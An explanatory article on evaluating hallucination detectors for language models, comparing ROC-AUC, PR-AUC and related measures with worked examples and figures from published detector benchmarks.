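# Scoring hallucination detectors: ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and the effect of low base rates

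## What does a hallucination detector output, and how are its errors counted?

Large language models write fluent text that is sometimes false or unfounded, and researchers call such passages hallucinations. A hallucination detector is any method that scores a piece of generated text for hallucination or gives a yes-or-no verdict. Dozens of detectors exist, and papers usually rank them by either the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) or the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Both are calculated from counts of hits, misses and false alarms.

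### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, so a statement is judged against facts about the world. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

In an older usage, a hallucination is text that its source doesn't support, even if the text happens to be true. A sentence in a summary is a hallucination, for example, if it has no basis in the article. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Asked where the games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document.

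Bang and colleagues exclude factual error from their definition of hallucination. They use the term only for text that conflicts with the input or isn't supported by it (intrinsic hallucination) and text inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination). If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but has not hallucinated, though the user still gets the wrong city. They avoid judging text against the world because that requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial. But few people can search a model's training data either, and *HalluLens* has to assume that Wikipedia is in it.

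Broadly defined, a hallucination is generated content that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. The difference between false and unsupported matters for any particular detector, because a method that compares text with a document will not flag a false sentence that repeats the document's own mistake. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) therefore treats hallucination as a property of the text together with the evidence available for checking it, so the same sentence can change label when the evidence changes.

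### Where the scores come from

One family of detectors looks for uncertainty. The best-known member is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D), depending on nothing but the random seed. The method samples several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, putting two answers together when each implies the other, and computes the entropy of the groups:

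$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

In the simplest variant, $p(c)$ is the share of sampled answers in group $c$. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split between two meanings gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Differences in wording alone do not raise the entropy, which is the advantage over computing it on the words themselves.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes every time, such as a common misconception learned in training, because the sampled answers all mean the same thing. Uncertainty in general is also an unreliable sign of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four benchmarks and found that their association with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The study used three fairly small,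 older models, so the result may not carry over to current ones.

Other detectors read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is. For token $i$ it takes the activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ at one late layer, forms a weighted sum, and squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

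$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ are learned from examples in which a second model, using web search, labeled names, dates and citations as supported or unsupported. The probe adds almost no computation and runs while the model generates text. It needs access to the generating model's internals, which outside users of closed commercial models don't have.

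An entailment checker compares generated text with a source, without using the model that generated it. The one in *MiniCheck* (2024) takes a sentence and a document and returns a score for how well the document supports the sentence. If there are several documents, it uses the highest score. Unlike the other detectors' scores, this one is high when the sentence is supported, so it has to be reversed to give a hallucination score.

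The last kind of detector is a second language model used as a judge. A judge can return a category, as in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), where GPT-4o-mini sorts answers into correct, incorrect and refused. It can also return a grade, as in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), where a prompted model assigns each claim a factuality score. Semantic entropy, probes and entailment checkers give graded scores, while a judge gives a grade or a yes-or-no verdict depending on the prompt. But according to *MiniCheck*, most checkers return scores near the two ends of their range, which makes the scores close to verdicts in practice.

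A graded hallucination score also has to tend higher for wrong responses than for correct ones. In a small study of 600 responses from compact models, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that three of six methods, including semantic entropy and a judge, tended to score correct responses higher.

### The unit being judged

Error counts depend on what is treated as one item, which may be a token, a sentence, a single factual claim, a whole response or a document. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a generated sentence saying that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The source contradicts one of the sentence's four claims, because the expert it quotes agrees that weather is beyond the airlines' control. This is one hallucinated item out of one when counting sentences, but one out of four when counting claims.

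Scoring a larger unit requires a rule for combining the scores or labels of the smaller units in it, and the choice of rule affects the result. Obeso and colleagues score a name or date by its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. Agnimo and colleagues count a whole response as hallucinated if human annotators marked even one passage in it. Under this rule, 100 hallucinated sentences make 100 responses count as hallucinated if each is in a different response, but only ten if they all fall in the same ten responses. Belikova and Rykov conclude that headline scores for different units are not directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

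### Thresholds and the four outcomes

To act on a graded score, a user has to pick a threshold and flag the units that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more sound text. Each threshold gives one operating point, which is a particular combination of hallucinations caught and sound text flagged. A judge that returns only verdicts has a single operating point, which its user cannot change.

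A hallucinated unit is usually counted as a positive and a sound unit as a negative. Comparing the detector's flags with the true labels gives four possible outcomes, which make up the confusion matrix. The share of hallucinated units in a pool is its base rate. For example, a pool of 10,000 generated sentences, 100 of them hallucinated, has a base rate of 1%. At its chosen threshold, a detector might flag 80% of the hallucinated sentences in this pool and 5% of the sound ones.

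| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 true positives (hits) | 20 false negatives (misses) | 100 |
| Sound | 495 false positives (false alarms) | 9,405 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Five common measures are calculated from these cells. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of hallucinated units that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound units that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged units that are hallucinated, and accuracy is the share of all units that the detector classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the formulas below, TP, FN, FP and TN stand for the four cells.

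| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 495 / 9,900 = 0.05 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 575 = 13.9% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all units | 9,485 / 10,000 = 94.9% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.24 |

Among 100 hallucinated sentences and 9,900 sound ones, a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 correctly flags 80 sentences and wrongly flags 495. A person who checks its flags will find about six sound sentences for every hallucinated one, even though both rates look good. *MiniCheck* calls for checkers with a low false positive rate for the same reason, since "most generated statements are correct".

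Accuracy is misleading when hallucinations are rare. A detector that never flags anything catches no hallucinations, but it gets the 9,900 sound sentences right and scores 99%, four points better than the detector in the example. For this reason, researchers who work with rare errors mostly avoid accuracy. Some use balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of recall and the share of sound units left unflagged. The detector in the example scores 0.875 and the one that never flags scores 0.5. This ranks them correctly, but the 0.875 doesn't show that the detector raised 495 false alarms.

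F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, treats hallucination as the positive class, while *MiniCheck* codes supported text as 1 and unsupported text as 0. In the running example, the same 10,000 decisions have an F1 of 0.24 if hallucinations are the positive class and 0.97 if sound sentences are, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which class is positive. *MiniCheck* avoids this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, which is the same whichever class is positive.

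### Why researchers want a number without a threshold

Every measure so far describes a detector at one threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold for the same detector flags 60 of the hallucinated sentences and 99 of the sound ones. Precision rises from 13.9% to 37.7%, and F1 rises from 0.24 to 0.46. Only the threshold has changed, so the detector is no better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart, and it now misses 20 hallucinated sentences that it caught before.

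The choice of threshold can change which detector appears to be best. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested entailment checkers on 11 datasets and scored them by balanced accuracy. Its best checker averaged 77.2% when the threshold was tuned separately for each dataset on validation data, and 75.6% when the threshold was fixed at 0.5. GPT-4o averaged 75.9% in both cases, evidently because it gave plain verdicts, so the checker beat it only with tuning. Tuning raised the average of an older checker, SummaC-Conv, from 61.0% to 69.8%.

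Both ways of setting the threshold are reasonable. Lei and colleagues tune it because commercial checking services let customers adjust the threshold, so it seems fair to test the best setting for each use. *MiniCheck* uses the midpoint of the score range because it aims to provide a checker that people can apply to new tasks without tuning. Tuning assumes that the user has labelled examples to tune on, while using the midpoint penalises a detector whose scores separate the two classes well but around a value other than 0.5.

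A shared threshold is even harder to choose because detectors use different scales. A probe returns a probability between 0 and 1, while semantic entropy over ten samples can reach 2.30, so a cut-off of 0.5 means something different for each. The threshold should also depend on how later users will weigh a missed hallucination against a false alarm, which people publishing a comparison seldom know.

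Detectors with graded scores all rank units from most to least suspect. We can measure how well that ranking separates hallucinated text from sound text across all possible thresholds, without choosing one. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC are two ways of summarizing this separation as a single number.

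## What do ROC-AUC and PR-AUC each measure?

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC are both computed from the same ranked list. Suppose a detector scores ten sentences, three of them hallucinated, and a researcher sorts all ten from most to least suspect. Lowering the threshold past one sentence at a time gives ten operating points. Each row below shows the result when the detector flags that sentence and every sentence above it.

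| Rank | Score | Truth | Hallucinated flagged | Sound flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | hallucinated | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | sound | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | hallucinated | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.70 | sound | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | sound | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
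| 6 | 0.50 | hallucinated | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.40 | sound | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.30 | sound | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.20 | sound | 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | sound | 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing. Each hallucinated sentence the detector flags moves the curve up by a third, because there are three, and each sound sentence it flags moves the curve right by a seventh. A perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top.

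The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Here precision starts at 1.00, drops to 0.50 at the second sentence, rises to 0.67 at the third and ends at 0.30, when the detector flags every sentence. The saw-tooth shape is normal, since each sound sentence the detector flags lowers precision without changing recall. A perfect detector has a precision of 1 until it has caught every hallucination.

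Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that on a fixed test set the points on the two curves correspond to the same confusion matrices, except where recall is zero. Anyone who has one curve and knows the numbers of positive and negative items can therefore draw the other. The two areas differ because ROC-AUC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, while PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall.

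### ROC-AUC counts pairs

Each sound sentence adds a column to the area under the ROC curve, one-seventh wide and as tall as the recall at that point. The column for the sound sentence at rank 2 has height 1/3, those for ranks 4 and 5 have height 2/3, and the last four have height 1. The total area is 17/21, or 0.81.

We can also get this number by counting pairs. Pairing every hallucinated sentence with every sound one gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The hallucinated sentence at rank 1 has the higher score in all seven of its pairs, the one at rank 3 in six, and the one at rank 6 in four, which makes 17 out of 21 again. The two calculations always agree because the height of each column is the share of hallucinated sentences that score higher than that column's sound sentence.

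ROC-AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item outscores a randomly chosen sound one. Statisticians know it as the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic. With $n_H$ hallucinated items, $n_S$ sound ones and scores $s$, it is

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{n_H\, n_S}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{j \in S}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second term gives half a point for a tie. Ties hardly matter for a probe with continuous scores, but they matter a lot for a judge that only answers yes or no. Take the detector that flags 80% of hallucinated sentences and 5% of sound ones. If those verdicts are all it returns, its ROC curve has a single corner and the area is 0.875, the same as its balanced accuracy. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, give the formula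 without the half point. Applied literally, their version would lower this judge to 0.76.

A detector that assigns scores at random ranks half of the pairs correctly on average, so its expected ROC-AUC is 0.5 at any base rate. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank items the wrong way round, and reversing its scores would turn an area of 0.37 into 0.63.

The base rate also has no effect on the ROC-AUC of a detector that works. Suppose each sound sentence in the list above appeared ten times with the same score, giving 3 hallucinated sentences and 70 sound ones. Each hallucinated sentence would still outscore the same share of sound sentences, so ROC-AUC would stay at 0.81. But someone checking every flag down to the last hallucination would read 30 sound sentences instead of three.

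### PR-AUC averages precision

The commonest way of calculating PR-AUC is average precision. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, defines it as

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are the recall and precision at the $n$-th threshold. Recall rises only when the detector reaches another hallucinated sentence, so all the other rows drop out of the sum. In the ten-sentence list the relevant rows are 1, 3 and 6, and average precision is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72.

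If we pick a hallucinated item at random and flag it along with everything that scores at least as high, PR-AUC is the average share of flagged items that are hallucinated. ROC-AUC is the average share of sound items that score below the randomly picked item. Only PR-AUC depends on how many sound items there are in total. When every sound sentence is repeated ten times, PR-AUC, computed as average precision, falls from 0.72 to 0.42.

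If scores are random, the items flagged at any threshold are a random sample of the pool, so precision stays near the base rate, and so does PR-AUC. In a pool of 10,000 sentences with 100 hallucinations, random scores would get a PR-AUC of about 0.01, so 0.30 would be far better than chance. If 30% of the sentences were hallucinated, 0.30 would be about what random scores would get.

In very small test sets, the chance level of average precision is higher than the base rate. Random orderings of three hallucinated sentences and seven sound ones have a mean average precision of 0.45, above the base rate of 0.30, because a hallucination ranked first by chance contributes a precision of 1.00. The excess shrinks quickly as the list grows, to about a tenth of a percentage point for the pool of 10,000.

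Readers need the chance level to interpret published scores. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a detector that samples several responses and checks a sentence against them. The test set contains 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3 (the WikiBio dataset), and the paper reports a PR-AUC of 72.96% for random guessing. This equals the share of sentences with errors. According to a survey, *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), annotators found major errors in 761 sentences and minor errors in 631.

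A later detector, *FactSelfCheck* (2025), reaches 92.45% on WikiBio, which is a good result, though random guessing would already score about 73%. On a second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, the best version of the detector scores 48.52%. These two scores alone don't show that the method works half as well there, because random guessing would score differently on each dataset.

### Which class is positive

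So far hallucinated sentences have been the positives. A researcher could instead treat sound sentences as the positives and reverse the scores, so that a high score means "probably sound". ROC-AUC wouldn't change, because every pair that the detector ordered correctly would still be in the correct order. PR-AUC would, because it would average the detector's precision in finding sound sentences, which are common.

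| Positive class | Chance level (base rate) | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sound, scores reversed | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The detector is the same in the first and second rows. In *SelfCheckGPT*, the same label swap moves the random baseline from 72.96% to 27.04%. If a researcher swaps the labels but forgets to reverse the scores, ROC-AUC becomes one minus its correct value, here 0.19, which is easy to notice.

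A PR-AUC is therefore ambiguous unless the positive class is named. Ding and colleagues report PR-AUC for their detector on several models and define it in terms of positive and negative samples, but don't say which are the hallucinations. The positives are almost certainly the correct answers, judging by the results on Belebele, a reading comprehension test with four answer options. One baseline has a ROC-AUC of only 57% there for Llama-3.1-8B but a PR-AUC of 92.6%. With ranking that weak, the positives must make up something like 90% of the answers. If they were hallucinations, the model would be getting about one question in ten right, when blind guessing gets one in four. So the high PR-AUC shows how well the method finds correct answers among mostly correct answers.

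Software can make this choice without the researcher noticing. The scikit-learn function treats the label 1 as positive unless the user specifies otherwise. With labels like *MiniCheck*'s, where 1 means supported, the default score would measure how well a checker finds supported text.

### How to join the points

Average precision treats the precision-recall curve as a staircase, whereas neighbouring points on the ROC curve can correctly be joined with straight lines. A user who wants an operating point between two thresholds can flip a weighted coin for each item to decide which threshold applies. The average recall and false positive rate then give a point on the straight line between the two original points on the ROC curve.

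With the same coin, precision follows a curve instead of a straight line. True positives and false positives still rise evenly, but precision is the ratio of true positives to all flags, and the number of flags also rises. Davis and Goadrich illustrate this with a dataset of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At point A a classifier has 5 true and 5 false positives, and at point B it has 10 and 30. Going from A to B therefore adds five false positives for each additional true positive. The first four columns below are their table, and the last one shows what a straight line would give.

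| True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (A) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 (B) | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Precision falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the straight line is too high everywhere between the two ends. The error grows when the points are far apart and there are many negatives. Their extreme case has 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and the classifier has only one operating point besides the end point, with a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Beyond that point the classifier provides no information, and the curve runs to the end point, where recall is 1 and precision is 0.008. A straight line to the end point gives an area of 0.50, while the correct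 interpolation gives 0.031. At a recall of 0.5, the straight line gives a precision of about 0.51, but the correct value is below 0.01.

This matters in practice because yes-or-no judges produce exactly this kind of curve. The judge in the running example has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.139 at its only operating point. Its average precision is 0.11, and the correct interpolation gives an area of 0.12. A program that starts the curve at a precision of 1 and draws straight lines gets 0.47. That roughly fourfold inflation alone might rank the judge above a detector with graded scores. The same distortion can affect checkers whose scores cluster at the two ends of the range, because many of their items tie or nearly tie.

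Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested how much this matters in practice. They ran ten popular tools on the output of a classifier that returned only yes or no for whether a blood cell was of a certain type. The tools gave six different PR-AUC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining points with straight lines gave the highest. Most of the tools gave identical ROC-AUC values.

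Rankings also changed with the tool and its settings: in a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, the same team, one of 13, could come first, tenth or last. Some of this variation came from other flaws in the tools, such as breaking ties by the order of items in the input file. Chen and colleagues recommend against joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, and recommend reporting the tool, its version and its method.

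*Precrec* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2016) found smaller differences when it compared tools on randomly generated data. PR-AUC values were very similar, especially for large datasets, and the results of straight and correct interpolation differed little. According to the paper, the interpolation method matters when neighbouring points on the curve lie far apart, which happens with small datasets, heavy imbalance or many tied scores. Hallucination test sets often have at least one of these properties.

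Average precision avoids the worst of the problem, and scikit-learn switched to it from straight lines in version 0.19. It is still a slightly different quantity from the area under the correctly interpolated curve. On the ten-sentence list, which has no ties, average precision is 0.72, while the correct curve and the straight lines both give 0.68. With thousands of items and few ties, the choice of method hardly matters. A reported "PR-AUC" is hard to trust when the judge has two or three possible outputs and the paper doesn't say how the number was calculated.

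### Measures that look at part of the curve

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC both include thresholds that few people would use. For example, few people would want a detector that flags 60% of sound sentences, but ROC-AUC gives that part of the curve the same weight as any other part of equal width. Several other measures use only the part of the curve that matters for a particular purpose.

Partial ROC-AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate $f$. Its largest possible value is $f$, and a random detector gets $f^2/2$, the area of the triangle under the diagonal. In the ten-sentence list, if at most two of the seven sound sentences may be flagged ($f$ = 0.29), the partial area is 0.14. Some researchers divide by the maximum, which gives 0.50 here. Others rescale so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Readers need both the limit and the scaling to interpret a partial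 area, since 0.50 is well above the chance value of 0.14 on the first scale but is exactly chance on the second.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is simpler. The researcher finds the threshold at which the detector flags, say, 1% of sound items, and reports the share of hallucinations it catches there. In the pool of 10,000 sentences, the stricter threshold catches 60 of the 100 hallucinated sentences and flags 99 of the 9,900 sound ones, so its recall is 0.60 at a 1% false positive rate. The measure describes one usable setting, but it needs a lot of sound items. With 100 of them, the 1% threshold depends on a single sentence, and with seven, the smallest false positive rate above zero is 14%.

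Obeso and colleagues score detectors on names, dates and similar entities, and report both ROC-AUC and recall at a 10% false positive rate, where one in ten sound entities is wrongly flagged. Their best probe, which they train together with small adjustments to the language model's weights, has a ROC-AUC of 0.905 on long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Despite the high ROC-AUC, it catches only 72% of the hallucinated entities at that false positive rate. Obeso and colleagues consider it insufficient for high-stakes use.

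The fixed-rate measure can also separate detectors with nearly equal ROC-AUCs. On the same answers, semantic entropy has a ROC-AUC of 0.714 and the plain entropy of the next token has 0.712. But at a 10% false positive rate, semantic entropy catches 39% of the hallucinated entities and plain entropy catches 30%.

The third measure, the false positive rate at 95% recall (often written FPR95), is the share of negatives that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the positives. Lower is better. In the ten-sentence list, reaching 95% recall means catching all three hallucinations. At that threshold the detector also flags three of the seven sound sentences, so the value is 0.43. This measure suits someone who needs to catch nearly every hallucination, but it depends heavily on the few positives that the detector ranks lowest.

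FPR95 also depends on which class is positive. Ding and colleagues report an FPR95 of 53.5% for their method on Belebele with Llama-3.1-8B. The reader has to infer the positive class from the other columns, and it appears to be correct answers. On that reading, a user who accepts 95% of the correct answers also accepts 53.5% of the hallucinated ones, so the method catches 46.5% of hallucinations while wrongly flagging 5% of correct answers. If hallucinations were the positive class, the same figure would mean that catching 95% of them requires flagging 53.5% of the correct answers.

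### Reading the two numbers together

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the token at which a hallucination begins. Their detector reads the internal activations of a small language model, SmolLM2, and labels each token as the start of a hallucination, the continuation of one, or neither. Only 265 of the 10,985 tokens in the test set are starts, a base rate of 2.4%. For detecting starts, the detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.895 and a PR-AUC of 0.362.

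Both numbers are correct and consistent with each other. The ROC-AUC means that, on average, a start outscores 89.5% of the 10,720 other tokens, which leaves more than 1,100 ranked above it. The PR-AUC could not be as high as 0.362 if every start were that far down, so some starts must be near the top of the ranking and others far below. A PR-AUC of 0.362 is 15 times the chance level of 0.024. At the setting used for the main results, the detector finds 23% of the starts and 54% of its flags are right, which amounts to roughly 61 starts found and 52 false alarms.

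The same detector's scores for continuation tokens are a good warning against comparing PR-AUC across base rates:

| Token type | Base rate | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a hallucination | 0.024 | 0.895 | 0.362 |
| Continuation | 0.266 | 0.735 | 0.446 |

The detector is much worse at separating continuations from other tokens, but PR-AUC alone makes it seem better at them because they are eleven times as common.

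The evidence for the detector is limited because the results come from one random seed and fairly small models. A much simpler probe gets a ROC-AUC of 0.900 and a PR-AUC of 0.330 at detecting starts. When Gupta and Buscaldi gave that probe activations from randomly chosen layers instead of the layers they had selected, its PR-AUC rose to 0.380 and its ROC-AUC fell to 0.854. A difference of 0.03 in PR-AUC between two of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

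When hallucinations are instead the majority, PR-AUC can make a useless detector look respectable. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tests nine detectors on models that answer questions about images from inside the digestive tract. The test set has 4,392 questions, twelve for each of 366 images. An automatic grader compares each answer with an expert-verified one, and anything short of a perfect grade counts as a hallucination. By this strict standard, 76.5% of the answers from one model, Google's MedGemma-4B, are hallucinated.

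One of the nine detectors, RadFlag, samples further answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. On MedGemma-4B it has a PR-AUC of 73.05%, below the chance level of 76.5%, and a ROC-AUC of 37.03%, also below chance. A reader needs the base rate to see this from PR-AUC, but not from ROC-AUC, where chance is always 50%. Because hallucinations are so common here, even a detector that ranked every correct answer as more suspect than every hallucinated one would have a PR-AUC of about 56%.

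| Detector | Model | Hallucination rate | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 37.0% | 73.1% |
| Average token probability | Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| ReXTrust | MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

The detector in the second row, which checks the probability the model assigned to its own words, has a lower PR-AUC than RadFlag even though it is far better at telling hallucinated answers from correct ones. The two detectors were tested on models with different hallucination rates, and as Lawal and colleagues point out, PR-AUC is directly comparable only between detectors tested on the same model. On MedGemma-4B, ReXTrust, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, is clearly better than RadFlag by both measures.

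A ROC-AUC of 37% means that RadFlag tends to give hallucinated answers lower suspicion scores than correct ones. This is probably partly because medical models can repeat the same wrong answer. Another model in the benchmark, when shown the cecum (the pouch at the start of the large intestine), answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. A method that looks for disagreement between samples will rate such an answer as safe. On MedGemma-4B, 15.3% of the hallucinated answers had this kind of high agreement.

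Researchers differ on whether ROC-AUC or PR-AUC should be the main metric. Gupta and Buscaldi use PR-AUC because they consider ROC-AUC too optimistic when positives are rare. Lawal and colleagues use ROC-AUC because it is less sensitive to the hallucination rate, which varies from 44.1% to 76.5% across their five models.

Li and colleagues also used ROC-AUC as the primary measure for ranking the 16 detectors in OpenHalDet. They tested the detectors on 17 datasets and left out responses in which the model declined to answer. ROC-AUC is practical for a benchmark like this because chance is 0.5 on every dataset, so an average over question answering, summarization and code generation has a clear meaning. An average of PR-AUC values would mix scores with different chance levels. However, ROC-AUC alone is not enough to work out how many of a detector's flags will be right.

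## Why can the two measures rank detectors differently, and which should be trusted?

The choice between ROC-AUC and PR-AUC matters because they sometimes rank detectors differently. Three of the detectors that Lawal and colleagues ran on the endoscopy answers are simple uncertainty scores. Two measure the entropy of the model's predictions at each token, with one taking the highest value in the answer and the other the average. The third is the average token probability from the earlier comparison. On answers from Lingshu-32B, a medical model, the three detectors scored as follows.

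| Detector | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy | 74.7% | 62.0% |
| Average token entropy | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Average token probability | 72.7% | 71.1% |

Maximum entropy ranks first of the three detectors by ROC-AUC but last by PR-AUC, where it scores nine points below average probability. Differences in test data can't explain the reversal, because all three were tested on the same labeled answers, and neither can a low base rate, because 44.1% of those answers were hallucinated.

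### Rankings reverse only when the curves cross

One curve dominates another if it is never below the other. Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a fixed dataset, one detector's ROC curve dominates another's if and only if its precision-recall curve does too.

The proof compares the two detectors at the same recall. At a recall of 0.80 in the pool of 10,000 sentences, each has flagged 80 hallucinations. Suppose one has also flagged 300 sound sentences and the other 495. The detector with 300 false alarms has the lower false positive rate (3% against 5%) and the higher precision (21% against 14%), so it does better on both plots. A detector with fewer false alarms at every level of recall therefore has the larger area under both curves.

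If ROC-AUC and PR-AUC rank two detectors in opposite orders, the detectors' curves must therefore cross. On Lingshu-32B, maximum entropy must raise fewer false alarms than average probability at some levels of recall and more at others. Crossing doesn't guarantee a reversal, since one detector can have the larger area on both plots. The theorem applies only to detectors tested on the same dataset.

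Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The detector behind curve I ranks over half of the positives near the top of its list. The figures for curve II match a detector whose recall rises in a straight line to 1 at a false positive rate of 0.25. At that point it has flagged all 20 positives and 500 negatives, so its precision is 20/520, or 0.038, and it is the same at every threshold up to there. A program that picked the curve with the higher ROC-AUC would choose curve II, although curve I's PR-AUC is more than thirteen times as high.

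Such disagreements are fairly common. *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (Flach and Kull, 2015) compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning experiments. The ROC-AUC and PR-AUC rankings were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.95, but the top model differed in 29% of the tasks and the top three differed in 65%.

These were general classification tasks, so the share could differ for hallucination detectors. Class imbalance seems to increase that share. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which tests methods for predicting missing connections in networks, found that the two measures often disagreed considerably when the test set had ten negatives for every positive.

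### Two detectors with opposite strengths

Two hypothetical detectors show what it means for users when the measures rank detectors in opposite orders. Both score the pool of 10,000 sentences, 100 of which are hallucinations. Detector A ranks 50 hallucinations at the top and scatters the other 50 at random through the rest of the list. Detector B ranks 10% of the sound sentences first, then all 100 hallucinations, then the remaining sound sentences.

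| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| PR-AUC | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Hallucinations in the first 50 sentences | 50 | 0 |
| Hallucinations in the first 1,090 sentences | about 55 | 100 |
| Sentences to read to find all 100 | about 9,800 | 1,090 |

ROC-AUC is the fraction of pairs of one hallucination and one sound sentence in which the hallucination scores higher. Detector A scores half of the hallucinations above every sound sentence and the other half above 50% of them on average, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. Detector B scores every hallucination above 90% of the sound sentences, so its ROC-AUC is 0.90.

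A's precision is 1 over the first half of its recall, which contributes 0.50 to its PR-AUC, and the scattered half adds less than 0.02. B's precision is 0 for the first 990 sentences, then climbs to 100/1,090, or 9.2%, by the last hallucination. It averages about 5%, so B's PR-AUC is about 0.05.

A reviewer with time to read only 50 sentences should use A, because its top 50 are all hallucinations and B's top 50 include none. A user who must catch every hallucination and can read 1,090 sentences should use B, because A's top 1,090 would miss about 45. Choosing a detector by ROC-AUC alone or PR-AUC alone would therefore give one of these two people the wrong one.

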